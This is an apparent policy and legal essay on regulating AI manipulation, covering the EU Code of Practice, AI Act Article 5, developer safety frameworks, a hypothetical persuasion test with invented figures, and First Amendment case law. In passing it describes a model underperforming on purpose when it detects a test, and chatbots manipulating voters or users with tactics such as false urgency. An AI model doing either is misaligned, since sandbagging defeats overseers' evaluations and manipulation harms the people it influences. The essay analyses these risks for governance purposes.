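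Several writers have given up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book that Noggle discusses, treats manipulation as a matter of degree, with no clear boundary. Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence is objectionable instead of whether it counts as manipulation. Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right if legislators start with the worst practices, and *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025) gives hidden terms and automatic enrolment in paid programmes as examples. In 2015 he concluded that any attempt to restrict manipulation in politics would probably be too vague and too broad. Regulators can apply Barnhill's suggestion more easily than any of the definitions, because they can look for one feature at a time.

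### The Code's definition, clause by clause

The definition of harmful manipulation in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* combines several of these ideas. Officials could apply much of it without reading the message.

The distortion must be "strategic", so someone must have planned it. Officials could look for evidence of a plan in the instructions given to a model, in a contract, or in the timing of posts, such as a thousand accounts starting to post on the same morning.

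The influence must target "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", which depends on who received it and how many. The Code sets no minimum number, but it lists a model's scalability and number of users among the possible sources of risk, and companies have those figures. A distribution list could show that 40,000 messages went to recently divorced men over fifty. The definition also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as religion or ethnic origin, and the data used to choose the recipients would reveal that too.

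The Code covers concealment in its clause on people who are unaware of the influence or can't reasonably detect it. An evaluator could ask a sample of users afterwards who they thought they had been talking to and what that party wanted from them, then compare their answers with the operator's instructions. The Code introduces the concealment clause with "particularly", so concealment makes a case worse but isn't required.

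The word "persuasion" is harder to apply because it also covers honest persuasion. Harmful manipulation "includes" significantly enhancing capabilities for persuasion, and under the glossary, such wording introduces the minimum a term requires. A company must therefore assess even a model that makes honest campaigning much more effective, and must use the undefined word "distortion" to separate the risk from the useful feature.

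Officials can't recognise a distorted belief without some idea of the undistorted one. They could compare the belief with the truth, but then they would have to know the truth. They could ask what a fully informed voter would think, but in practice that usually means what the officials themselves think. A less intrusive method would be to tell people exactly how the model influenced them and ask whether they stand by their new opinion. Susser and colleagues observe that people who find out they have been manipulated "feel played", and Sunstein writes of a justified sense of betrayal. If nine in ten people stood by their new opinion, it would be hard to call the change a distortion. But people tend to defend opinions they already hold, and some will feel betrayed merely because the chatbot came from the other party.

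The glossary defines "deception" as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, so identifying it always involves the truth, but some truths are less controversial to check than others. If a model claims to be a volunteer called Anna, the developer's records show otherwise. If it tells voters that polling stations close at six when they close at eight, the election authority can correct it. If it says that immigration has raised rents by a fifth, an official has to choose between economists who disagree. The glossary also counts evading oversight as deception, for instance when a model does badly on purpose because it detects a test, and an evaluator can investigate that without a view on politics.

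A company could write a policy on deception that covers only claims about the speaker, claims about voting procedures, and evasion of oversight. The policy would leave out much of what worries people about misinformation, but officials from opposing parties could apply it the same way.

Signatories are still working out how to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Their taskforce discussed how to identify scenarios of such manipulation at its third meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

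### The ban in Article 5

The AI Act bans some manipulation outright, with narrower wording. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, quotes Article 5(1)(a) as covering systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. According to the law firm Wiggin, the result must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm".

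Unlike Article 5, the Code has no condition on harm, and it covers beliefs as well as behaviour. It asks companies only to assess and reduce a risk, so a wide definition causes fewer problems than it would in a ban. But Article 5 explains distortion better than the Code does. EU consumer law has applied nearly the same words to sellers since 2005, so regulators and courts have experience with them.

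The Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Officials can enforce a ban on subliminal techniques without considering the message. For example, an inspector can count video frames to find an image that flashes by too fast to notice. EU media law already forbids subliminal techniques in commercial communications, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. Deciding whether a technique is manipulative or deceptive requires judgement.

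The European Commission published guidelines on the banned practices in February 2025 (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law but aren't binding. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, so the word "purposefully" seems to describe the technique more than the company's state of mind. Personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself under the guidelines.

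The guidelines also give examples of systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, some of which the law firm Arthur Cox lists. They include a companion chatbot designed to keep users engaged without manipulative or deceptive practices, and a system that uses subliminal techniques to encourage healthy choices. Susser and colleagues would call the subliminal techniques manipulative whatever their purpose. The guidelines accept them because of the choices they encourage, which is a judgement about content, although few people would object to it when the goal is healthy eating.

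The same reasoning does not work in politics. To ban an election chatbot under Article 5, an authority would have to find that voters, or somebody else, had suffered significant harm, and voting for a lawful party is not a harm. If the authority treated the loss of an informed choice as the harm, whoever gained from it, every distorted vote would count as significant harm and the condition would exclude nothing. Article 5 is better suited to a chatbot that persuades a lonely user to hand over his savings, a case that the Code's definition leaves out.

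### A test that does not take sides

A developer that has to measure manipulation can avoid judging political positions by having the same model argue both sides of a question. Evaluators then score how the model argued and how much it changed people's minds, not which side was right. Anthropic published a similar test for political bias in November 2025. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, written from opposing political perspectives, and another model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. Scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test measured whether models treat both sides alike, so a model that manipulated both sides equally could still score well.

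A test of manipulation therefore also needs to measure technique and effect. Suppose evaluators agree on a list of tactics, such as false urgency, guilt, threats of social rejection and lies about who is speaking. They run conversations on three issues, with a control group for each. They also test a version of the model that must avoid the listed tactics but may use any argument. The figures below are invented.

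| Issue and side argued | Replies with a listed tactic | Opinion shift, ordinary model | Opinion shift, tactics forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent cap, for | 12% | 9 points | 8 points |
| Rent cap, against | 11% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Nuclear power, for | 10% | 10 points | 9 points |
| Nuclear power, against | 13% | 9 points | 8 points |
| Immigration quota, raise | 9% | 4 points | 4 points |
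| Immigration quota, lower | 31% | 11 points | 6 points |

The company has set two limits in advance. Listed tactics may appear in at most 15% of replies on average, and the rates on the two sides of any issue may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The model's average is about 14%, which meets the first limit, but its 22-point gap on immigration exceeds the second. Making the model equally manipulative in favour of higher quotas would close that gap but raise the average to 18%, above the first limit. The company can meet both limits only by making the model use the tactics less.

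In the last two columns, the ordinary model moves people 7 points further towards lower quotas than towards higher ones, and the gap is 2 points without the tactics. The tactics therefore account for 5 of the 7 points. The remaining 2 may exist because the side for lower quotas had better arguments or because more people were open to them. The company should leave that gap alone, because removing it would mean weakening one side's honest case.

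The test is affordable, at least for a large company. If participants' answers typically vary by about 25 points, evaluators need roughly 400 people in each group to detect a 5-point difference reliably. The table has 12 groups, so the test needs about 4,800 people plus the controls. On nuclear power, the tactics add only 1 point, and detecting that difference would take about 10,000 people in each group. The Code calls for large enough samples and suggests blinding, so that the people who count the tactics know no more than they need to. They could read transcripts with the names of parties and policies replaced by neutral words, though they would often guess the originals.

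However, the test does not check whether claims are true, so a model could invent statistics for both sides and pass. Lin and colleagues found that models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, and the test would not detect this without a separate fact-check.

The choice of issues also matters. Arguments for and against rent caps make a fair pair, but "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines don't cause autism" do not, and a test that paired them would reward a model for arguing both equally well. The evaluators therefore have to decide which questions are open, which is also a judgement of content. But they would make it once, in public, before they knew how the model had scored, so it would be much easier to challenge than thousands of decisions about individual messages.

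People can also dispute which tactics belong on the list. A campaigner on floods and a campaigner on crime both appeal to fear, and a list that treated the first appeal as information and the second as scaremongering would favour one side. Human judges and an AI judge often disagreed about difficult examples in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

A model that refuses to argue for one side produces no tactics on that side and would look harmless, so evaluators have to count refusals separately. Average effects can also hide the people a message harms most. Sunstein notes that the same advertisement may manipulate some people and merely prompt others to think. Finally, the test measures how a model argues when told to. The Dutch chatbots that steered voters towards two parties had no such instruction. Finding that kind of slant takes a different test, in which the model answers ordinary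 questions from people with many different views.

### What developers measure

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the company's *critical capability level* if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result. Google said it was turning its earlier research on how AI manipulates people into something it could test for. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level. The level is defined by effect and harm, so nobody has to decide whether a model's position is correct. But the result depends heavily on which settings Google treats as high-stakes and how much change it considers substantial.

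OpenAI moved in the opposite direction and dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous models, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk on persuasion. The revised framework covers only severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit those criteria and that much of the problem needed solutions across society. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of covert influence operations.

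These reasons resemble the American statutes, which also measure harm in deaths and dollars. They explain why persuasion doesn't belong in a framework for sudden catastrophes, but they don't show that persuasion is harmless. OpenAI signed the full Code months later, so it has to assess harmful manipulation in Europe and define risk tiers for it, even if its own framework omits it. It can do this in a document that only the AI Office sees.

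At least one other developer took the simpler course of adopting the Code's list, so its framework has four primary categories: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This satisfies the Code's requirement to identify the risk, but a category heading gives little indication of what score would make a company hold back a model.

The approaches also differ in what the company must know about its customers. Google's level applies to the model, so the company can measure it before anyone uses the product. To enforce its ban on campaigning, OpenAI has to find the campaigners among hundreds of millions of users and decide, for example, whether a tenants' association that wants a leaflet about rents is campaigning.

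### Measures ranked by what an enforcer must know

Developers and regulators can limit manipulation in several ways. The table orders them by how much an enforcer needs to know about the message, from nothing to whether it is true.

| Measure | What the enforcer must find out | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that one is talking to an AI | Whether software writes the replies | Whether this was obvious anyway |
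| Machine-readable marking | Whether a file carries a detectable mark | Whether the mark should have survived editing |
| Action against coordinated accounts | Who controls the accounts and how they act together | Whether they are volunteers sharing a script |
| Limits on covert targeting | Which personal data selected the recipients, and what they were told | Which messages are political |
| Staged access | Who the customer is and what the model is for | Which customers deserve trust |
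| Topic refusals | What the message is about | Where the topic ends |
| Filters for false claims | Whether the message is true | Any contested fact |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose transparency rules took effect in August 2026, already requires the first two measures. A chatbot doesn't have to identify itself if it is obviously an AI, and companies must mark output only as far as this is technically feasible. Neither duty depends on what the output is about.

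Other parts of Article 50 require officials to examine content more closely. A company that publishes a deepfake must disclose it, and the definition of a deepfake covers only material that people would falsely take to be authentic. A company that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on "matters of public interest" must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. An official therefore has to decide whether an article on school meals concerns the public interest, but not whether the article is right.

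Platforms can find coordinated accounts from their creation dates, shared devices and posting times. The 25,000 or so TikTok accounts in the Romanian case became very active two weeks before the vote, a pattern that someone could notice without understanding the posts. AI can now make each fake account write differently, so the text is a less useful clue and the technical traces matter more. The likely mistake is to remove real supporters who post a party's script from their own accounts.

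Limits on covert targeting concern who receives a message more than what it says. Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation has required online political advertisements to carry a label showing who paid for them, and has restricted the use of personal data to target them. The rules are neutral between parties, but someone still has to decide which advertisements are political. Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU altogether, and Meta blamed requirements it called unworkable. This suggests that a rule can ignore opinions and still fail to protect speech, because small parties lost a cheap way to reach voters.

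With staged access, a developer first gives a model's strongest persuasive abilities to a few vetted customers. A health service might get access to help people stop smoking, while an anonymous customer who wanted 5,000 personas would be refused. The developer checks identity and purpose, and could use a result like the failed immigration test above to decide when to apply such limits. But vetting can also become political. A developer that approved a climate charity and rejected a group that opposes wind farms would be choosing between opinions, even if it never read their messages.

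To enforce a topic refusal, the enforcer has to identify the subject of a request but doesn't have to judge which side an answer favors. A model that declines to recommend any party, as Copilot did in the Netherlands when it refused to express a preference, treats all parties alike. The refusal may still affect some parties more than others, because an established party has offices, donors and journalists who already know its views, while a new party may depend more on what voters can learn by asking a model.

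Filters for false claims come last because the enforcer has to judge the message itself. They work best on simple facts that an official body settles, such as the date of an election, and soon become difficult beyond that. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts which claimed that Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, after governments and scientists had reopened the question of a laboratory accident, but users whose posts had been removed had already lost three months of debate. A chatbot filter would block a sentence before anyone had read it, and nobody outside the company would know what it had blocked.

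The strongest objection to filters is that they let someone settle public arguments in advance, and that person will sometimes be wrong. Even an accurate filter might block one side's claims more often than the other's, and the people it blocked would have no way to tell whether it was accurate or biased.

Filters also miss much of the manipulation they are meant to catch. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Both statements are true, so a filter would pass either. It would also pass any one-sided argument made only of true statements.

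The measures at the other end of the table may instead do almost nothing. Disclosure made no difference to persuasion in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Foreign operators who are already breaking election law won't label their messages, so a labeling rule mostly burdens honest people. Sunstein notes that a true disclosure can be manipulative if it focuses attention on one feature that matters less than it seems to, and gives labels on genetically modified food as a possible case. Readers may likewise distrust an accurate article because it is labeled as machine-written.

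Disclosure and marking also don't address the most serious scenario. A popular assistant could lean slightly towards one party and still comply with every measure in the first four rows, because its users know they are talking to an AI, no fake accounts are involved, and nobody is targeted in secret. To find the slant, somebody has to read the answers and compare them with those given to people with other views. The matched test makes that comparison fairer, but the evaluators still have to look at what the assistant said.

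## Whether a US law on AI manipulation could survive the First Amendment

A state that wanted to correct a political slant in a popular AI assistant would have to look at what the assistant tells people, and American courts distrust laws that depend on the content of speech. To test how much courts might allow, suppose California added harmful manipulation, as the EU's Code of Practice defines it, to the risks SB 53 covers, and dropped the thresholds of deaths and damage for this risk alone. A large developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it finds and reduces the risk that its model distorts the beliefs of large populations. The attorney general could sue if the developer broke its own framework.

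The amendment would impose a duty to inform the public and a duty to reduce the risk. A court could strike down one and keep the other.

### Whether a chatbot's answers count as speech

The analysis below assumes that the First Amendment gives AI output some protection as speech, which the Supreme Court has not decided. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a Character.AI chatbot's messages as speech. A year earlier, in a case about social media feeds, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that leaves its decisions to an AI tool is still expressing anything. Developers think they are still expressing something. When xAI sued to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination in April 2026, it argued that developing a model is itself an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI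 over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

Even if the developers lost this argument, other people's rights would be at stake. A campaign that uses a model to write a leaflet is speaking through the leaflet, and voters have a right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The decision rested on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read the material, so it didn't matter whether the foreign publishers had rights.

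A ruling that a chatbot's answers are not speech would therefore help California defend the duty to reduce manipulation, but it would hardly help defend the duty to publish a framework, because a framework is the company's own statement.

### What the state would have to prove

American courts mostly use three tests for laws that restrict speech or force people to speak, and the choice of test often decides the case.

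| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based rules, and forced statements outside commerce | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Most rules on commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, and a rule that serves it without reaching much too far |
| The *Zauderer* test | Forced commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, and no undue burden |

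The last test is named after an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that the state could require him to mention the costs.

The duty to reduce manipulation would almost certainly face strict scrutiny, because an official can't tell whether a message distorted anyone's beliefs without considering what it said. In the master's thesis *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Gmeiner (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the AI Act's narrower ban on manipulative systems. Gmeiner adds that the Supreme Court has refused to let governments restrict speech for affecting its audience too strongly, and that terms such as "manipulative techniques" might be too vague.

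In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that lies as such deserve no First Amendment protection, so California would need a stronger defense than that manipulation is a form of lying. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under a law against lying about military decorations, which the Court struck down by six votes to three.

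Four justices held that a statement doesn't lose protection merely because it is false. Two more, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, thought a narrower law might be constitutional. Breyer pointed out that older laws against lying, such as those on fraud, usually require proof that the lie harmed someone. He also thought prosecuting lies was especially dangerous in politics, even though a political lie may change how people vote.

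Under *Alvarez*, the government can still punish some lies, but much of the content that persuaded people in the persuasion experiments was accurate and one-sided. Such speech has an even stronger claim to protection than the false boast in that case.

### The election deepfake case

Christopher Kohls, who publishes political videos as "Mr Reagan", made a parody advertisement in 2024 that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to say things she had never said. California's AB 2839, passed the same year, allowed anyone who received such a recording to sue if it looked authentic and was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The law also covered fake recordings of election officials and voting machines. Satirists could publish such recordings if they labeled them as manipulated.

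Kohls and two other plaintiffs, including the satirical site The Babylon Bee, challenged the law. Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for them in August 2025 (*Kohls v. Bonta*). He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and mentioned the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. But he found that the law failed in almost every other respect, and several of his reasons would apply to the amendment.

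Judge Mendez held that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint because it punished only fakes that hurt a candidate, not those that helped one. The amendment would do better on this point, since the Code's definition covers manipulation in favour of any party or cause.

A manipulation law would do worse on the question of harm. California compared AB 2839 to the traditional rules against defamation and fraud, which don't violate the First Amendment. Mendez answered that those rules deal with harm that has already happened, whereas AB 2839 punished speech that was merely likely to cause it. Laws on frontier AI are supposed to prevent disasters, so a manipulation duty modeled on them would have the same defect.

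Vagueness would also be a problem. Mendez gave the example of a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please her supporters and put off other voters, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her prospects. The state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody. An attorney general would find it just as hard to say whether a chatbot that discussed burglary with 100,000 voters had informed them or distorted their beliefs.

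Finally, Mendez thought California had not tried less restrictive methods, such as public education, fact-checking and the notes that users attach to misleading posts on X. The amendment has a better defence here than AB 2839 had, because nobody can attach a note to a voter's private conversation with a chatbot. A judge might accept this and still ask why the state had not first paid for independent tests of popular chatbots and published the results.

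The ruling binds no other court, and the injunction protects only the plaintiffs. Earlier that month, Mendez had struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to take down election deepfakes that users reported (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). He ruled that federal law pre-empted all of it (Adams, *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos*, 2025) and did not decide the First Amendment question. *Kohls* is therefore a guide to how the tests apply, but the decision with more authority in California concerns a law that did not ban anything.

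### Why a duty to report is also at risk

California passed AB 587 in 2022 to make large social media companies explain how they moderate content. Twice a year, each company had to tell the attorney general whether its terms of service defined six kinds of content: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference, and (after an amendment) the distribution of controlled drugs. It had to supply any definitions, describe any policies on these kinds of content, and report how many posts it had flagged and removed. A company that omitted or misrepresented this information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day. The law didn't require companies to remove any content or to have a policy on it.

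X Corp., the company behind X, sued. The trial judge applied the *Zauderer* test and refused to block the law, reasoning that it asked only for facts about existing policies. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The three appeal judges found that the reports went beyond facts about a product because they would reveal the company's opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". Their example was a company having to disclose whether it regards posts about election fraud as misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports weren't commercial speech and the law singled out particular kinds of content. California did not argue that the reporting rules could pass it.

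The case was at an early stage, so the court held only that X was likely to win, but its reasoning covers most of what the amendment would require. In a framework on harmful manipulation, a company would have to explain what it counts as distorting people's beliefs and how it distinguishes that from honest campaigning, and those are opinions about politics. In one respect the amendment would be harsher than AB 587. A company with no definition of disinformation could report under AB 587 that it had none, but the amendment would require every company to adopt a position on manipulation and publish it.

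The court also explained why calling a law a transparency measure is not enough to make it constitutional. If it were, a state could force any business to publish its political views because customers might find them useful. One of the court's examples was a law requiring a platform to disclose its managers' party affiliations.

*X Corp.* leaves some room for reporting duties. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on the parts of AB 587 that mention no particular content, such as the duty to describe how automated moderation works. It suggested that a company might disclose whether it moderates certain kinds of speech, or publish a sample of removed posts, without defining or explaining anything, but it did not say such laws would survive. Two other appeals courts had applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to Texas and Florida disclosure rules that named no controversial categories, but the Supreme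 Court later sent those cases back on other grounds. The Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't bind courts in New York or Illinois. New York passed a close copy of AB 587, and X challenged it in court in June 2025.

### Facts and forecasts in the cases of 2026

Later decisions have clarified which disclosures courts will accept. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, 2026). It voted two to one to let the state require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as factual commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

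The same judges found two other requirements likely unconstitutional. One covered emissions by suppliers, customers and other independent parties, which they considered too remote from the company's own business. The other required companies to report their financial risks from climate change, which the judges said called for predictions and subjective, potentially ideological judgements.

The comparison with AI is close. A developer that published how often its model lied in a test would be reporting on its own product, as a factory does when it reports its emissions. If it had to report what political campaigns and foreign agents might do with the model, it would be describing other people's conduct, though a company that runs the model on its own servers knows more about its customers than an oil company knows about the drivers who buy its fuel. An assessment of what the model could do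 to democracy would be a politically sensitive prediction.

As it stands, *Sanchez* is unfavorable to SB 53, because a framework on catastrophic risk also contains forecasts. However, a forecast about weapons is much less ideological than one about election campaigns. The decision could still change, since the losing parties had until 23 November to ask for a rehearing. Judge Mark Bennett, who had also sat in the *X Corp.* case, dissented in part and would have blocked all the emissions reporting.

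No company appears to have challenged SB 53 under the First Amendment so far. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and its survey of such laws includes SB 53. New York's RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, which gives companies less reason to sue over it.

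A lawsuit over California's AB 2013 may settle the rules for all these laws. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a generative model. xAI sued California in late 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and objects that the law forces it to speak and to give away trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the law modest but expects the complaint to preview arguments against other laws. Supporters compare the summary to the ingredient list on packaged food, according to Swift (2026), who describes the case as the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court.

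The trial judge in xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's AI disclosure law, refused to suspend it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the judge applied intermediate scrutiny and that California wants the appeals court to use a more lenient test, which would also make other disclosure laws safer. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November 2026 and referred to recent rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. Judges' questions don't always predict their rulings. If California wins, the state could require companies to disclose facts about how they built their models, but that would not by itself protect a duty to publish opinions about manipulation.

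### What states can still regulate

Several older kinds of law reach parts of what people call manipulation, and they rarely run into trouble with the First Amendment.

Fraud is the clearest case, because a state can punish someone who uses a chatbot to lie to pensioners and take their savings. The lie causes a loss. A state can also stop a company from misleading customers about its own products, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. If a developer advertised its assistant as politically neutral but secretly instructed it to favour a party, consumer law might apply. California could also sue a developer for breaking a promise it made freely. Enforcing a promise that the state forced the developer to write would be harder to defend, because the state could then use the developer's framework to impose restrictions on speech that it couldn't impose directly.

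States also have good grounds to forbid lies about how to vote. In a 2018 case about political clothing at polling stations, the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt states could prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Mendez likewise suggested in *Kohls* that California could limit its law to false statements about when, where or how people vote. Prosecutions for such lies can still fail for lack of evidence. Prosecutors won a conviction against Douglass Mackey, who in 2016 posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message, but an appeals court threw it out in 2025 because the government had not proved that he joined a conspiracy.

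Laws requiring bots to identify themselves are somewhat less certain to survive. Since 2019 California has forbidden people to use a bot to sell something or influence a vote while deceiving someone about its artificial identity. Gmeiner thinks that an American copy of the AI Act's rule on identifying chatbots would probably survive, because it requires only a simple factual notice. That argument is convincing for a company's customer service bot but weaker for a campaign's chatbot, because the Supreme Court protects anonymous political speech. In 1995 it ruled for Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax in Ohio. A rule that bots must not deny being machines when asked should be easier to defend than a rule that every message carry a label. Mendez objected to AB 2839's label partly because it could fill the whole screen.

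Legislators can also regulate conduct. Federal regulators fined the consultant behind the fake Biden calls for disguising where the calls came from, so they didn't need a law against deceiving voters. A state could similarly punish people who open thousands of accounts under false names or break into a database to find targets.

But courts look at how a law works, whatever the legislature calls it. California barred employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about the employer's political or religious views, and argued that this regulated conduct. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2026 because the law applied only when the employer gave an opinion on those subjects, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California's "Captive Audience" Meeting Ban on Hold* (2026). Limits on data can fail for a similar reason. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that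 barred drug companies from using pharmacy records to target marketing to doctors but let others use the records for other purposes. A rule against using personal data only for political persuasion would be open to the same objection.

### The amendment with the best chance

A duty to reduce what the Code calls harmful manipulation would very probably be struck down. A duty to assess the risk and publish the assessment would be more likely to survive, but in California it would have to overcome both *X Corp.* and *Sanchez*.

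The state could instead ask for the results of tests in which a model argues both sides of an issue. Figures on how often the model used a listed tactic, and how much it changed people's views, are facts about a product. California could cite earlier Ninth Circuit authority that a fact doesn't become controversial merely because it is connected to a controversial subject. But if the state chose the issues and tactics to test, it would be deciding which political arguments deserve suspicion. If each company chose its own, the requirement would be easier to defend, but the figures would be harder to compare. This version might survive intermediate scrutiny, but nobody can say with confidence that it would.

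The safest version would drop "manipulation" and "distortion" altogether and ask for two figures that people of any party could check. Its core could read:

> With each new frontier model, a large frontier developer shall publish how often, in tests it ran and described, the model denied being an AI to a person who sincerely asked, or misstated the official date, place, method or eligibility rules for voting.

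The sentence covers only facts about the company's own product, like the emissions figures that survived in *Sanchez*. It requires no definition of disinformation and no forecast about democracy. A strict judge could still call the duty content-based because it names a subject. California would reply that *Zauderer* allows factual disclosures even though they necessarily concern some subject, as the notice about court costs did.

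The legislature should put the duty in its own section, with a clause allowing courts to strike it down without affecting the rest of the law. Adding it to the definition of catastrophic risk would give opponents a reason to challenge the weapons provisions too. Courts usually respect such clauses in California, though Mendez found no part of AB 2839 worth saving. A separate law could punish people who knowingly use a model to mislead voters about voting procedures, while the developer would have a duty to report.

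This version would not cover the slanted assistant or the chatbot that wins votes with accurate, one-sided facts. It might discourage developers from releasing a model that falsely claims to be human, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the model would be no less persuasive if it told the truth.

### The same amendment in a European court

European judges would approach the question differently. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows limits for listed reasons, including public safety and the rights of others. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a law authorises the limit clearly enough, whether the limit serves a listed aim, and whether it is necessary in a democratic society. To decide whether it is necessary, the judges weigh how much the measure restricts speech against how badly society needs it. EU courts apply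 a similar test to Article 11 of the EU Charter. Gmeiner observes that American law has no comparable step for content-based rules, which the state can't defend by showing that other interests outweigh free speech. American judges do weigh interests in some other cases, as Breyer did in *Alvarez*.

European and American courts have reached different conclusions about restrictions on political speech. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television by nine votes to eight, in a case brought by an animal rights group that had tried to broadcast an advertisement about the treatment of primates. The majority accepted that the ban kept wealthy groups from dominating the debate. Three years earlier, the US Supreme Court had rejected similar reasoning in *Citizens United*, which freed companies to spend money on election messages. In 2022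 the EU's General Court upheld a ban on broadcasts by the Russian state channel RT, partly because it considered them a propaganda campaign in support of the war in Ukraine. An American court would be very unlikely to accept a similar ban on a channel's content.

Not every rule against falsehood passes the European test, however. During Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, Sergei Salov handed out copies of a forged newspaper reporting that the president, Leonid Kuchma, had died. A Ukrainian court gave him a suspended prison sentence. The Strasbourg court found in 2005 that his conviction violated Article 10. It noted that he had distributed few copies and had not written the story, and that the punishment was severe. It added that people may discuss information even if they strongly suspect it is untrue.

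A European court would probably uphold the amendment's duty to assess manipulation, because an assessment doesn't block anyone's speech and the aim is serious. It would scrutinize an order to make a model refuse questions about immigration much more closely, since the European Court of Human Rights gives governments little freedom to restrict political debate. The vagueness that troubled Mendez would also matter, because a European law must be clear enough that people can foresee how it will affect them.

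The two approaches would probably differ most over a law like AB 2839. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, but the law failed because California could have tried other methods. A European judge with the same evidence could have asked whether those methods would work as well, and whether the burden on satirists was too heavy for the benefit. She might have struck down the requirement for a label that filled the screen but allowed a narrower ban on fakes meant to deceive.
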